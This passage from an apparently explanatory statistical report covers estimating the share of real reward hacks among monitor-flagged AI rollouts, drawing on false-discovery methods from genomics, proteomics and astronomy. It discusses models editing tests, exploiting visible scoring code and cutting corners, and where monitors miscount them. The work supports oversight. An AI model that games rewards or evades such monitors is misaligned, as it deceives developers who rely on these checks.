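where φ is the standard normal density, the primes are its derivatives, and each Wk is a random number with mean 0. The variance of Wk is the average of ρ^k over all pairs of scores. The W1 term shifts the histogram, the W2 term widens or narrows it, and the W3 term skews it. W2 plays the part of Efron's A, since a histogram with only that term has variance 1 + √2 W2. Later terms are usually small because powers of ρ shrink. All the derivatives die away quickly at high scores, which is why the tails stay thin.

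If the distortion follows the W2 term alone, fitting a normal curve to the centre of such a histogram (central matching) would underestimate the true share in both batches. In the wide batch from the table, it would overcorrect, fitting a width of 1.15 instead of 1.10. It would then predict about 585 false flags when there are 490, and put the true share at 10% instead of 25%. In the narrow batch, it would put the true share at 33% instead of 44%. Both estimates are still closer to the truth than the 47% and 5% from ignoring the correlation.

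Sun and Stephens's program, cashr, fits the first ten terms of Schwartzman's formula together with a flexible distribution of real effects. They tested it on simulated effects added to the liver noise, with a 10% limit on false discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule stayed within the limit on average in every setting, but its false discovery proportion was often far above 10% in wide batches and far below it in narrow ones. locfdr was too cautious in wide batches and missed many real effects. cashr's proportion was closest to 10% in every setting.

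Sun and Stephens also compared left and right ventricles from mouse hearts, with only two pooled samples of each. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule identified 4,130 of 17,191 genes as different, while cashr and locfdr identified none. The histogram was wide only in the shoulders, so they attribute most of the width to correlation. The number of genes that truly differ is unknown, but 4,130 is suspiciously many to find from four samples.

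cashr would be hard to use on monitor scores because it assumes that each null score is standard normal on its own. A developer could only arrange that with a good reference set. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* avoids the assumption by using at least three scores per case. Its method, eFDP, works out the two groups from how the scores agree, treating them as unrelated once you know whether the case is null. Three monitors that work in different ways might come close to this. Three prompts to the same judge would not, because they would share its mistakes.

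Cai and Jin found that strong correlation also favours Efron's fit over the Fourier method. They simulated 10,000 cases in which each score was built from a run of random draws that overlapped with its neighbours' runs, and varied the overlap from none to 50 draws. With independent scores, the squared error of their Fourier estimate of the null's width was about a third of that of Efron's estimate. At the largest overlap, the Fourier error had grown almost tenfold, while Efron's had little more than doubled. They explain that correlation adds random error but hardly changes the bias, so it affects Efron's estimate less, since that estimate has more bias and less random error. Efron's estimate of the null's mean was better at every level of correlation, including none.

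No fitting method helps much when a batch contains a few large clusters. Suppose the 10,000 rollouts come from just ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.3 between honest scores on the same prompt. The histogram is then the sum of ten bumps, each narrower than the standard normal. The highest bump would typically be centered about 0.85 above the average, and that one prompt would produce around 120 false flags. Fitting a curve to the middle of the histogram cannot distinguish this bump from a cluster of hacks. The same problem arises if 200 honest rollouts all look like cheating because they ran into the same broken test file.

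Correlated hacks cause the opposite error. If a checkpoint has learned one exploit that works on a third of the prompts, thousands of hacks may have similar, moderate scores. The fitted null then absorbs many of them, as in the earlier example with 40% hacks.

### 625 prompts with 16 rollouts each

A more typical batch has many small clusters. Suppose the 10,000 rollouts are 16 attempts at each of 625 prompts, again with a correlation of 0.3 between honest scores on the same prompt. Survey statisticians summarise the effect of clustering with the design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance of an average:

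design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5

The 10,000 rollouts give as precise an estimate of the average score as about 1,800 independent ones would (10,000 ÷ 5.5). The typical error is about 2.3 times (√5.5) what the usual formula gives.

The design effect depends on what the developer is averaging. Two honest rollouts whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 rarely both pass a high threshold, so the correlation between their flags is only about 0.08. The design effect for the number of false flags is therefore about 2.25, and the number typically varies by 27 instead of 18. Correlation also makes estimates from a reference set less accurate. With 1,000 independent reference rollouts, the estimated share of real hacks was typically off by 12 points, but it would be off by about 18 if those rollouts came from about 63 prompts with 16 attempts each.

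The shape of the histogram, however, hardly changes. Sun and Stephens point out that if scores came in identical pairs, with no correlation between pairs, the histogram would still look standard normal. Correlation that runs through the whole batch distorts it, even when the correlation is weak. By Schwartzman's formula, the 625 small clusters would typically change the width of the null by less than 1%, and the ten large clusters by about 7%.

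The clustering of the hacks may matter more than that of the honest scores. If the 200 hacks come from about 13 prompts on which the model cheats every time, a new sample of prompts could easily contain 9 or 17 instead. The number of hacks caught would then typically vary by about 45.

To get an interval that allows for all this, the developer can resample whole prompts, a procedure called the cluster bootstrap:

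1. Draw 625 prompts at random from the 625 in the batch, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 16 rollouts of each prompt drawn.
3. Refit the null and recalculate the share of flags that are real hacks.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the example, with the false-positive rate held at 3.5% and the hacks concentrated in 13 prompts, this would give an interval of roughly 14% to 43%. Resampling single rollouts as if they were independent would give about 25% to 37%, which is too narrow. Refitting the null for each resample would widen both intervals.

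The interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. It doesn't account for the judge's bias or the checkpoint's particular behavior, because both are the same in every resample. It also doesn't account for a wrong assumption about the shape of the null. If the honest scores have a heavy upper tail, every resample has one too, and the interval is centered on the wrong value. An exploit that appears in none of the 625 prompts can't appear in any resample either. When a bug affects an environment that many prompts share, the developer should resample environments instead of prompts, but ten environments are too few for a reliable interval.

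### Reducing the correlation or living with it

One remedy is to subtract what the scores share. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* describes several methods that estimate the main shared factors behind a set of test statistics and remove them. These methods require the correlations between the statistics, which geneticists can estimate from the many samples behind each gene's score. A developer with one score per rollout has no such data and must rely on known groupings, for instance by subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its 16 rollouts.

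Subtracting the average score of a prompt's 16 rollouts removes differences between prompts, but it also removes some or all of the score increase from hacks. If one rollout is a hack that raises its score by 2.65, the subtraction removes only 0.17 of that increase. If eight are hacks, it removes half, and if all 16 are, it removes the whole increase and their scores look ordinary. If the developer has reference rollouts on the same prompt, subtracting their average score is safer.

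Another remedy is to keep one score per prompt. Choosing one of the 16 rollouts at random removes the correlation that comes from sharing a prompt, but leaves only about 31 flags, ten of them real hacks. Even with a known null, the estimated share would typically be off by 12 percentage points. Averaging the 16 scores uses all the data, but it shows which prompts the model tends to hack rather than how many flagged rollouts are hacks. It easily detects a prompt that the model hacks every time, which would score 4.5 standard deviations above the honest prompts, but a prompt with a single hack would score only 0.3 standard deviations above them.

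A developer who mainly wants a trustworthy list can use a rule whose guarantee still holds when scores are correlated. The best-known correction for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule divides its limit by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 rollouts. A 10% limit becomes roughly 1%, and the running example would keep about 11 flags instead of 63. Researchers rarely apply the correction, because simulations suggest that the uncorrected rule usually stays within its limit. Nguyen and Fithian (2025), in *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model*, call leaving it out "a bet" that the limit holds, which nobody has proved for most realistic kinds of correlation.

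Their own procedure, IndBH, requires only a list of which p-values might be related, in whatever way. This suits a batch where rollouts of the same prompt are dependent but rollouts of different prompts are not. IndBH tests each p-value without using the others in its group, so a suspicious rollout can't make it easier to flag another rollout of the same prompt. If the Benjamini–Hochberg rule flags at most one p-value per group, IndBH gives identical results. In simulations with many groups, an improved version of IndBH found nearly as many real effects as the uncorrected rule. The gap would probably be larger for reward hacks, because they tend to share prompts. IndBH also can't correct for a biased judge, because the bias makes every rollout's score dependent on every other's.

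**E-values** require no knowledge of the correlations at all. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. One way to get an e-value is to convert a p-value with the formula

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

for some κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. To keep the false discovery rate within α among K hypotheses, the e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which

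k × (kth largest e-value) ÷ K ≥ 1 ÷ α

and reports the top k. For every hypothesis it reports, 1 ÷ k is at most αE ÷ K. The false discovery proportion is the sum of 1 ÷ k over the false discoveries, so it can't exceed the sum of αE ÷ K over all the true nulls. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, which makes the average of the whole sum at most α. Correlation doesn't matter, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the terms are related.

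The e-BH procedure can be very conservative. In the running example, with κ = 0.5 and a 10% limit, it would normally flag nothing, because one score per rollout rarely gives enough evidence. E-values are more useful when a researcher can keep collecting data, because the e-values from successive experiments can be multiplied.

Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them this way in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). They wanted to find patterns in a model's behaviour, such as kinds of dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. Each hypothesis concerns a pattern, not a single rollout, so an investigator can test it on as many new prompts as the budget allows. Existing methods, in which a language model probes the target and reports what it notices, had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%. The researchers then gave each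 method half of its budget to find patterns, spent the other half on fresh tests of those patterns, and applied e-BH with a 10% limit. This brought the false discovery rates down to around the limit but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

Part of that loss arises because e-BH needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and a generous maximum requires stronger evidence for each one. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number it actually tested. To keep the guarantee nearly intact, it limits what information from earlier results it can use to choose the next hypothesis, and it stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough or the hypothesis has used its share of queries. Across two text tasks and three image tasks, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

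A developer could use a similar approach for reward hacking by testing patterns such as "the model edits the tests more often when they are writable". This would not show how many of the 503 flags are real, because e-BH, like the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, selects which results to report rather than estimating how many in a given list are real. Madras and colleagues needed such an estimate to check their results, and had no list of true behaviours. They tested every reported pattern again on 100 new queries and applied Storey's estimator to the p-values. They could do this because they had designed each test and knew how its p-values would be distributed if the pattern were not real.

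## How did these methods fare in genomics?

Geneticists have used false discovery rates for more than twenty years, mostly on data where nobody knows which genes truly differ. Many published examples therefore show only that changing the null changes the answer. Fewer studies compare the answer with a known truth, and in those the empirical null has a mixed record.

### Three studies without an answer key

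Efron's main examples come from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in one sample. The first study compared 50 healthy men with 52 prostate cancer patients on 6,033 genes. The centre of the histogram matched the standard normal curve, so Efron used the theoretical null. The bin described earlier, with 17 genes where he expected 2.68 null ones, comes from this study. Overall, he estimated that 7% of the genes, about 420, were non-null, but only 51 had a local fdr of 0.20 or less, and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a 10% limit selected 60.

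Most of the other non-null genes have moderate scores, where null genes outnumber them. Only about 11% of the non-null genes reached a local fdr below 0.20, compared with about 25% of the hacks in the running example. Efron expected a repeat of the study to give a different list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first. Including more men would make each gene's score more precise. Efron projected that doubling their number would lower the average local fdr of a non-null gene from 0.68 to 0.44, and that tripling it would lower it to 0.34.

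The second study compared seven breast cancer patients who had a BRCA1 mutation with eight who had a BRCA2 mutation. The central peak of the 3,226 scores was much wider than the standard normal. With a 10% limit, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule made 107 discoveries using the theoretical null and none using the empirical null. Statisticians had been using this dataset to compare methods, presuming that a better method makes more discoveries. Storey and Tibshirani used the same tumours to estimate that a third of the genes were non-null.

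The third study compared four men who had HIV with four who did not, and its peak was too narrow. The empirical null had a width of 0.75, and using it raised the number of discoveries among 7,680 genes from 22 to 180.

Efron found plausible causes for both mismatches. Some of the BRCA2 patients' microarrays were correlated, which makes the t-statistics more variable than their formula implies. In the HIV data, the odd-numbered arrays resembled each other and so did the even-numbered ones. Each group of patients had two odd and two even arrays, so the differences between the groups varied less than they should have. These are good reasons to distrust the theoretical null. But nobody had a list of the genes that truly differed, so there is no way to tell whether 107 or 0 was closer to the truth in the BRCA data, or 22 or 180 in the HIV data.

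The same is true of a leukaemia dataset that Sun and Stephens reanalysed, with 72 patients and 7,128 genes. At a 10% limit, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule found 1,579 genes that differed between two types of leukaemia, locfdr found 282, and their own program, cashr, found 385. They suspect locfdr overcorrected, because its null had a width of 1.58 and they calculate that correlation alone is unlikely to produce a normal-shaped null wider than about 1.4. Their calculation assumes that each null score is standard normal on its own, so unobserved covariates could still have widened the null.

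### Experiments with planted differences

In a spike-in experiment, researchers change the amounts of RNA from chosen genes in the samples, so they know which genes differ. Landy and Parmigiani used one such experiment to test fdrSAFE against the three programs it averages. It had two conditions with three samples each, and 36% of the 5,370 genes truly differed. The table shows the lists the programs produced at an estimated false discovery rate of 5%.

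| Program | Genes listed | False discoveries | Actual false share | Share of true differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locfdr | 2,378 | 574 | 24% | 93% |
| fdrSAFE | 1,843 | 255 | 14% | 82% |
| fdrtool | 1,687 | 189 | 11% | 77% |
| qvalue | 1,262 | 99 | 8% | 60% |

Every list had more false discoveries than the program estimated, and locfdr's list had almost five times as many as estimated. A developer whose estimate was off by the same amount would believe that 95% of the flagged rollouts were real hacks when only 76% were.

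locfdr probably erred because it fitted a normal null to statistics whose null distribution has heavier tails. With three samples per group, the theoretical null is a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has about 15 times as much area above 3 as the standard normal. qvalue instead received p-values calculated from the t-distribution. One would expect the many non-null genes to cause the opposite error, by making locfdr fit too wide a null. Landy and Parmigiani did not test the heavy-tail explanation, though they suggest a heavier-tailed null as a future improvement to fdrSAFE.

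The qvalue program produced the most accurate list even though it estimated that all the genes were null. Many null genes had p-values close to 1, which pushed Storey's estimate of the null share above 1, so the program capped it at 1.

The programs estimated the null share better in simulations, but only when they were given a good null. The true share was 0.80, and qvalue, which received p-values from an exact or nearly exact null, had median estimates within 0.005 of it in all three simulations. locfdr and fdrtool fitted their own nulls, and their median estimates were too high, ranging from 0.84 to 0.92 for locfdr and from 0.89 to 0.92 for fdrtool. At worst, they missed about three fifths of the non-null cases.

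In *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, Korthauer, Kimes and colleagues (2019) started with RNA measurements from 48 yeast samples grown under a single condition, so any two groups should have been alike. They drew two groups of five or ten samples each and added artificial differences to 7.5% or 30% of the genes, or to none. They repeated each setting 100 times and also ran a large set of pure simulations.

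Korthauer and colleagues compared eight methods, and most of them, including the Benjamini–Hochberg rule and Storey's method, kept the false discovery rate within its limit in most settings. Another of the eight, FDR regression, comes in two versions, one with a theoretical null and one with an empirical null. They left the empirical version out of their main results because of its "unstable and inferior performance". This is mainly evidence about the harm an empirical null can do, because the theoretical null should have been roughly right for randomly drawn groups of yeast samples, so fitting a new one could add little except error.

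Another method sorted the tests into 20 groups, using outside information about each test, and estimated local false discovery rates within each group. In the simulations, it made too many false discoveries with 10,000 or fewer tests (at most 500 per group). It also failed when fewer than 20% of the tests were non-null. A developer who splits 10,000 rollouts, 2% of which are hacks, into 20 kinds of task would meet both conditions for failure.

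### Shuffled patients

Researchers can also create data with a known answer by shuffling the group labels, which removes any real difference between the groups. In *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) took RNA measurements from 109 melanoma samples, 51 from before treatment with the drug nivolumab and 58 from during it, and shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times. Any gene that a method reported as different between the groups in a shuffled dataset was therefore a false discovery.

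DESeq2 and edgeR, the two most popular programs for this kind of comparison, both calculate p-values by assuming that RNA counts follow a negative binomial distribution. With the false discovery rate limited to 5%, DESeq2 found 144 genes in the real data and edgeR found 319, with only 36 in common. DESeq2 found more genes in 85% of the shuffled datasets than in the real data, and edgeR did in 79%. Of the 319 genes edgeR found in the real data, 194 turned up again in at least half of the shuffled datasets.

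The false discoveries looked convincing. The programs were more likely to select a gene in the shuffled data if it had a larger apparent difference in the real data. The spurious genes were also often related to immunity, as a researcher studying an immune therapy would hope. Li and colleagues traced the errors to outliers. In every gene that the programs wrongly selected in at least 10% of the shuffled datasets, some samples had values that did not fit the negative binomial model.

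They did not try an empirical null, and one fitted to the bulk of the scores might not have helped. The same genes kept producing extreme results while the rest may have behaved normally, so the centre of the histogram might not have shown the problem. The equivalent for rollouts would be a small class of honest work that the monitor always scores as suspicious.

Li and colleagues could use a shuffled dataset to measure false discoveries but not missed ones, so they also built datasets in which they shuffled some genes and kept the real differences in others. On these, only the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of the measurements, consistently kept false discoveries within the limit. Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, found a flaw in this comparison. Most programs first normalise the data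 by adjusting each sample for its total RNA count. The genes with real differences changed those totals, so normalisation created false differences in the shuffled genes. Li and colleagues had run the Wilcoxon test without normalisation. When Hejblum and colleagues ran it on the same normalised data as the other methods, it exceeded the limit too.

Ge, Li and colleagues agreed in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* (2024) that the comparison had been unfair. In a new simulation with a 5% limit, the Wilcoxon test's false discovery rate was 3.5% without normalisation and 7.9% with it. They maintain that the result from fully shuffled data stands, because the samples there are interchangeable and there is no real difference for normalisation to spread. Hejblum and colleagues share the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR.

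The two sides still disagree about which test is best, and a third group disputes the remedy. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, found that winsorization, which replaces outliers with less extreme values, substantially reduces false positives from DESeq2 and edgeR. Ge and colleagues responded by simulating data that followed the negative binomial model and had no outliers. Both programs still made too many false discoveries, with or without winsorization.

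### When the bulk carries real signal

The zero assumption failed in genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of DNA variants for links to a trait such as height.

These studies are prone to confounding by ancestry. If one ancestral group is taller for any reason, every variant that is more common in that group will appear to be linked with height. Geneticists measured the problem with the genomic inflation factor. *Genome-wide association study in 176,678 Europeans reveals genetic loci for tanning response* gives the definition, in which each variant's χ² statistic is its squared z-value:

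λ = observed median χ² ÷ median χ² expected if every variant were null

The expected median is about 0.455. A λ of 1 means the middle of the distribution looks null, and a larger λ means it is too wide. The standard correction, genomic control, divides every χ² statistic by λ. This amounts to using an empirical null with its mean fixed at zero and its width set to √λ. In the running example, it would give a width of about 1.02 and put the true share among flags at 25% instead of 32%.

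That error is modest because only 2% of the rollouts are hacks. For many traits, though, thousands of variants have tiny real effects. Suppose every variant had one, and together these effects raised the standard deviation of the z-values from 1 to 1.2. Then λ would be 1.44, and dividing the statistics by it would give them exactly the distribution expected by chance. Genomic control would remove the entire signal as if it were confounding. In real studies of such traits, much of the inflation turned out to be signal.

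The histogram alone could not have revealed this, because confounding and many small effects widen it in the same way. Geneticists needed a second piece of information about each variant, and they found it in linkage disequilibrium (LD), the tendency of people to inherit neighbouring variants together. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* describes how to calculate a variant's LD score by adding up its squared correlations with all the variants in a window around it. A variant with a high score is correlated with many neighbours, so it is more likely to reflect a real effect nearby. Confounding by ancestry should affect variants equally whatever their LD score.

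LD score regression therefore fits a straight line:

expected χ² = intercept + slope × LD score

The slope measures real genetic signal, and the amount by which the intercept exceeds 1 measures confounding. Suppose variants with an LD score of 50 have an average χ² of 1.12 and those with a score of 150 average 1.32. The slope is then 0.002 and the intercept is 1.02. At an average LD score of 100, the mean χ² is 1.22, and confounding accounts for 0.02 of the 0.22 excess over 1, or 9%, whereas genomic control would have attributed the entire excess to confounding.

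The LD scores come from a separate reference panel of genomes, as *How to estimate heritability* explains, so the trait data do not influence them. The method still assumes that confounding does not affect the slope. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* treats this claim as an argument to re-examine.

The same difficulty is greater in studies of gene activity and of DNA methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes, because a trait like age affects so many sites. *Controlling bias and inflation in epigenome- and transcriptome-wide association studies* (van Iterson, van Zwet and Heijmans, 2017) simulated data with no inflation and found that λ rose well above 1 as the share of true associations went from 5% to 20%. It also found that the null can be shifted. In one comparison of gene activity with age, the null had a mean of 0.23 and a width of 1.5. Shuffling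 the data gave a mean near zero and a width of 1.1, so it missed most of the shift and the extra width.

Their program, bacon, fits three normal curves to the scores at once. The middle curve is the null. The other two, one with a positive mean and one with a negative mean, account for the true associations, which would otherwise widen the null. They tested bacon at a 5% significance level on simulated data with strong hidden confounding, both alone and after another program, CATE, had estimated the hidden factors and adjusted for them.

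| Adjustment for hidden factors | Correction of the null | False-positive rate | True associations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 72% | 72% |
| None | Genomic control | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| None | bacon | 2.9% | 5% |
| CATE | None | 6.0% | 86% |
| CATE | bacon | 5.8% | 86% |

bacon did better than genomic control, but nearly all the improvement came from adjusting for the hidden factors. Without that step, an empirical null could keep false positives down only by giving up almost every real association. Once CATE had removed the confounding, bacon had little left to correct. In a second simulation, with correlated scores, bacon's false-positive rate was 5.4%, and it found 80% of the true associations, compared with 73% for genomic control.

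Van Iterson and colleagues combined real data from four groups of people, with methylation data for 2,203 people and gene activity data for 1,910. After correction with CATE and bacon, they linked 15,967 methylation sites and 1,020 genes to age, and 1,128 sites and 301 genes to smoking. The strongest results included ones that earlier studies had consistently reported. For 57 genes, smoking was associated with both the gene's activity and nearby methylation. This agreement between separate measurements is good evidence that many of the discoveries are real, but it doesn't show what share are false. *A multivariate approach to identify association between peripheral blood DNA methylation* (2025) applied bacon to markers of Alzheimer's disease, again assuming that the central curve is the null.

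### Decoys and planted errors in proteomics

Proteomics, a related field that studies proteins, relies on manufactured null cases instead of a fitted curve. A mass spectrometer breaks peptides (short pieces of protein) into fragments and records their masses. Software then matches each pattern of masses to the peptide in a database that fits it best, and some matches are wrong.

In a target–decoy search, the database also contains fake sequences, such as real ones written backwards. If there are equal numbers of real and fake sequences, a wrong match should land on a decoy about as often as on a real sequence. So if 10,000 real sequences and 100 decoys pass the threshold, about 100 of the 10,000 real matches, or 1%, are probably wrong. The decoys are a reference null that is easy to make. But the estimate depends on the assumption that wrong matches are equally likely to land on either kind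 of sequence, and Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard* that the search can't directly evaluate the false matches among the real sequences.

Entrapment is a way to audit the estimate. The researcher adds sequences from a species that isn't in the sample, and the software treats them as ordinary targets. Any accepted match to one of them is a known error. *ProjDIA* (2026) describes such a test on a human cell line, with sequences from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* added to the database. If the software accepts T real targets and E entrapment sequences, the estimated false discovery proportion is

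E × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (T + E)

where r is the number of entrapment sequences in the database divided by the number of real targets. The 1/r accounts for wrong matches to human sequences, which nobody can see. Suppose the two sets are equally large, so r is 1, and a tool that claims a 1% false discovery rate accepts 10,000 peptides, 80 of them from the wrong species. The visible errors are only 0.8%, which seems to confirm the claim. The formula gives 1.6%. The visible rate alone can show that a tool breaks its limit but never that it keeps to it.

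Even specialists have made mistakes with these audits. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) identified three common ways of checking a tool's claimed error rate. One is invalid, one gives only a lower bound on the errors, and the third is valid but too weak to detect many failures. As a result, they write, proteomics researchers have limited insight into whether their tools control false discoveries, especially for data-independent acquisition, a newer way of collecting the data. They propose a formal theory of entrapment to make the checks rigorous.

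### What carries over to rollouts

For gene scores, fitted widths of 1.5 and 0.75 were informative because they could be compared with the theoretical width of 1. Monitor scores have no theoretical null, so a fitted width of 1.5 would only describe the monitor's scale.

Geneticists can also measure the same gene again in new patients, and a false discovery will usually disappear. A rollout can't be repeated in this way, because running the same prompt again produces a different rollout, which may be honest even if the first was a hack. Scoring the same transcript again with the same monitor repeats the monitor's mistakes. The closest equivalent to replication is to have a person read the transcript carefully, but that requires the scarce human labels the developer was trying to do without.

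The genomics practice of planting known cases carries over to rollouts much better. A developer could hide 1,000 rollouts known to be honest in the batch and count how many the monitor flags. If the fitted null predicts 35 and the monitor flags 60, the null's tail is too thin. As in a spike-in experiment, the developer could also add known hacks and check whether the estimated number of hacks rises by the right amount. The planted rollouts have to resemble the real ones, and the dispute over normalisation shows how later processing can spoil the test. If the developer adds hacks to a prompt's rollouts and then subtracts the prompt's average score from each, the hacks raise that average, so the honest rollouts' scores fall even though the rollouts are unchanged.

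The lesson of genomic control applies if a model cuts small corners in most of its rollouts, because a null distribution fitted to the bulk of the scores would count them as normal. As with the DNA variants, the solution would be to use information from outside the scores, such as how easy each task is to exploit.

Suppose the agent could see the scoring code in half of the running example's 10,000 rollouts, and all 200 hacks occurred there. The monitor would flag about 175 rollouts in the half with hidden code and 328 in the other half. The difference, 153, estimates the number of hacks among the flags. That is 30% of all flags, close to the correct 32%, and the estimate requires no assumption about the shape of the null. It does assume that seeing the scoring code doesn't change honest rollouts' scores. An honest agent might well open the file to understand the task, and if that raised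 the monitor's score, the developer would count the extra flags as hacks.

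## How did these methods fare in astronomy?

Astronomers rarely have ground-truth labels either, but they know their instruments well enough to simulate realistic noise. In some surveys, they can also rearrange real data so that no true signal survives. Either method can provide a null distribution without guessing its shape from the bulk of the scores.

### Stars and galaxies in an image

In a telescope image, each pixel is a case. Null pixels show only background sky, and the rest contain light from a star or galaxy. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Astrophysical Data Analysis* (Miller, Genovese and colleagues, 2001) introduced astronomers to the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. It compared the rule, at a 5% limit, with two older methods on simulated images of a million pixels, 40,000 of them sources. One older method flagged every pixel more than two standard deviations above the background,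 and the other, the Bonferroni method, divided 5% by the number of tests so that even one false detection was unlikely. The table gives averages over 100 images.

| Rule | Source pixels found | False detections | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 31,497 | 22,728 | 42% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% limit | 30,389 | 1,505 | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 27,137 | 0 | 0% |

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule found nearly as many source pixels as the two-standard-deviation threshold, with one-fifteenth as many false detections. The test was easy in one respect, because the p-values were calculated using the same background distribution that had generated the images.

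Miller and colleagues also estimated how many detections were false after the threshold had been set, which is what a developer with 503 flags would need to do. Another team had already chosen a brightness threshold for the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a small patch of sky. About 0.76% of background pixels would pass that threshold by chance, or 7,600 in a million, and 70,444 pixels had passed it. So about 11% of the selected pixels were probably false.

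That calculation treats pixels as independent, but a telescope blurs each point of light over several of them. The usual correction for correlated tests uses the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … as a divisor. In *A new source detection algorithm using FDR* (2002), Hopkins, Miller and colleagues tried a milder version that stops the sum at the number of pixels in one blurred point. That number was 18 in their images, which reduces the divisor from about 12.4 to 3.5. They call this a "compromise" and have no proof for it. In 100 simulated images with 72 sources each, it kept the average share of false pixels within the limit.

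The same compromise for 16 rollouts per prompt would divide the limit by about 3.4. With a 10% limit, the running example would then keep about 27 flags, compared with 63 without a correction and 11 with the full correction.

Hopkins and colleagues built the rule into Sfind 2.0, a program for radio images. The program estimates the background rather than assuming it is known. It fits a normal curve to the histogram of pixel brightness in each region of the image, so each region has its own empirical null. They warn that leftover artefacts from image processing can produce more false pixels than the normal curve predicts, sometimes in clumps that look like sources. *A 22-year Southern Sky Survey for Transient and Variable Radio Sources* (2010), which used the program with a 10% limit, describes the program's estimates of the background noise as "occasionally unreliable".

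The limit also applies to pixels, but astronomers want to count stars and galaxies. With a 10% limit, slightly more than 10% of the sources were false when every pixel in a source had to pass the threshold. When only the brightest pixel had to pass, the share could be almost 20%. The gap could be much larger for a developer who reports distinct exploits instead of rollouts. Suppose the 160 real flags in the running example come from ten exploits, while the 343 false ones are unrelated and each count as a separate finding. Then 32% of the flags are real, but only 10 of the 353 distinct findings are, or 3%.

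### Shadows of objects beyond Neptune

The Taiwanese-American Occultation Survey (TAOS) looked for small icy bodies in the Kuiper Belt, the region beyond Neptune. Most are too faint to see, but when one passes in front of a star, the star dims for about a fifth of a second. A case is one star's brightness at one moment, measured by several telescopes. The planners expected 10 billion to a trillion tests a year and perhaps only tens of real events.

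With so many tests, a useful threshold needs a false-alarm probability of around one in a trillion. Liang, Rice and colleagues, in *Statistical Methods for Detecting Stellar Occultations by Kuiper Belt Objects*, showed how to reach it with little reference data. They rank each new measurement against earlier ones from the same telescope, much as a conformal p-value does. With 10,000 earlier measurements, the smallest possible p-value is about one in 10,000. But if a star falls below that level on three telescopes whose noise is independent, the probabilities multiply to one in a trillion. In their simulation, going from one telescope to three reduced the false-alarm probability from one in 10,000 to one in a trillion, while the share of events detected fell only from 3.6% to 3.5%. (Both shares are low because most of the stars were faint.)

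Three monitors together could get below the floor on conformal p-values in the same way, if their errors on honest rollouts were independent. The telescopes' errors were sometimes correlated. *The TAOS Project* (Lehner, Coehlo and colleagues, 2010) describes nights when fast-moving cirrus clouds dimmed the same star on several telescopes. The correlation was stronger between two telescopes six metres apart than between either of them and a third about 100 metres away. Subtracting a moving average removed slow changes but not these fast ones, so the team tested each observing run for remaining dependence between telescopes and discarded the runs that failed, using a cutoff they had chosen by eye. A developer could check whether monitors share errors by comparing their rankings of reference rollouts.

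*First Results From The Taiwanese-American Occultation Survey (TAOS)* (Zhang, Bianco and colleagues, 2008) reports no statistically significant events in the survey's first two years. The analysis covered 2.3 billion tests at a threshold where Lehner and colleagues expected 0.23 false alarms. The team could still set an upper limit on how many such objects exist, which requires an estimate of how many real events the search would have caught. The equivalent for a monitor is its catch rate, which can't be determined from the scores of unlabelled rollouts.

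### A lower bound on the number of real signals

Liang and colleagues also considered fitting a two-part mixture to all the p-values to estimate how often real events occur. In simulations, the estimate was unreliable when they assumed the wrong distribution for the real events. *Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses* (Meinshausen and Rice, 2006) avoids this problem by giving only a lower bound on the share of real cases. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, whatever the real cases look like.

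Let Fn(t) be the fraction of all p-values at or below t. If every case were null, this fraction would be about t, give or take some random variation. Meinshausen and Rice calculate a margin large enough that, with 95% confidence, null cases alone would stay within it at every t at once. Any excess beyond the margin must come from real cases:

lower bound = the largest value, over all t, of [Fn(t) − t − β √(t(1 − t))] ÷ (1 − t)

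The square root makes the margin proportional to the typical random variation at t. The multiplier β depends only on the number of cases and the confidence level. Dividing by 1 − t corrects for the subtraction, which treated all the cases as null.

For 10,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, β is about 0.031. In the running example, about 396 rollouts have p-values below 0.025. Subtracting the 250 expected from null cases and a margin of 48 leaves 98, or 100 after the division. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the batch contains at least 100 hacks; it actually contains 200. The same margin implies that at most about 407 of the 503 flagged rollouts are honest, so at least 19% are real hacks. Because the margin covers every threshold, the developer can choose the threshold after looking at the scores.

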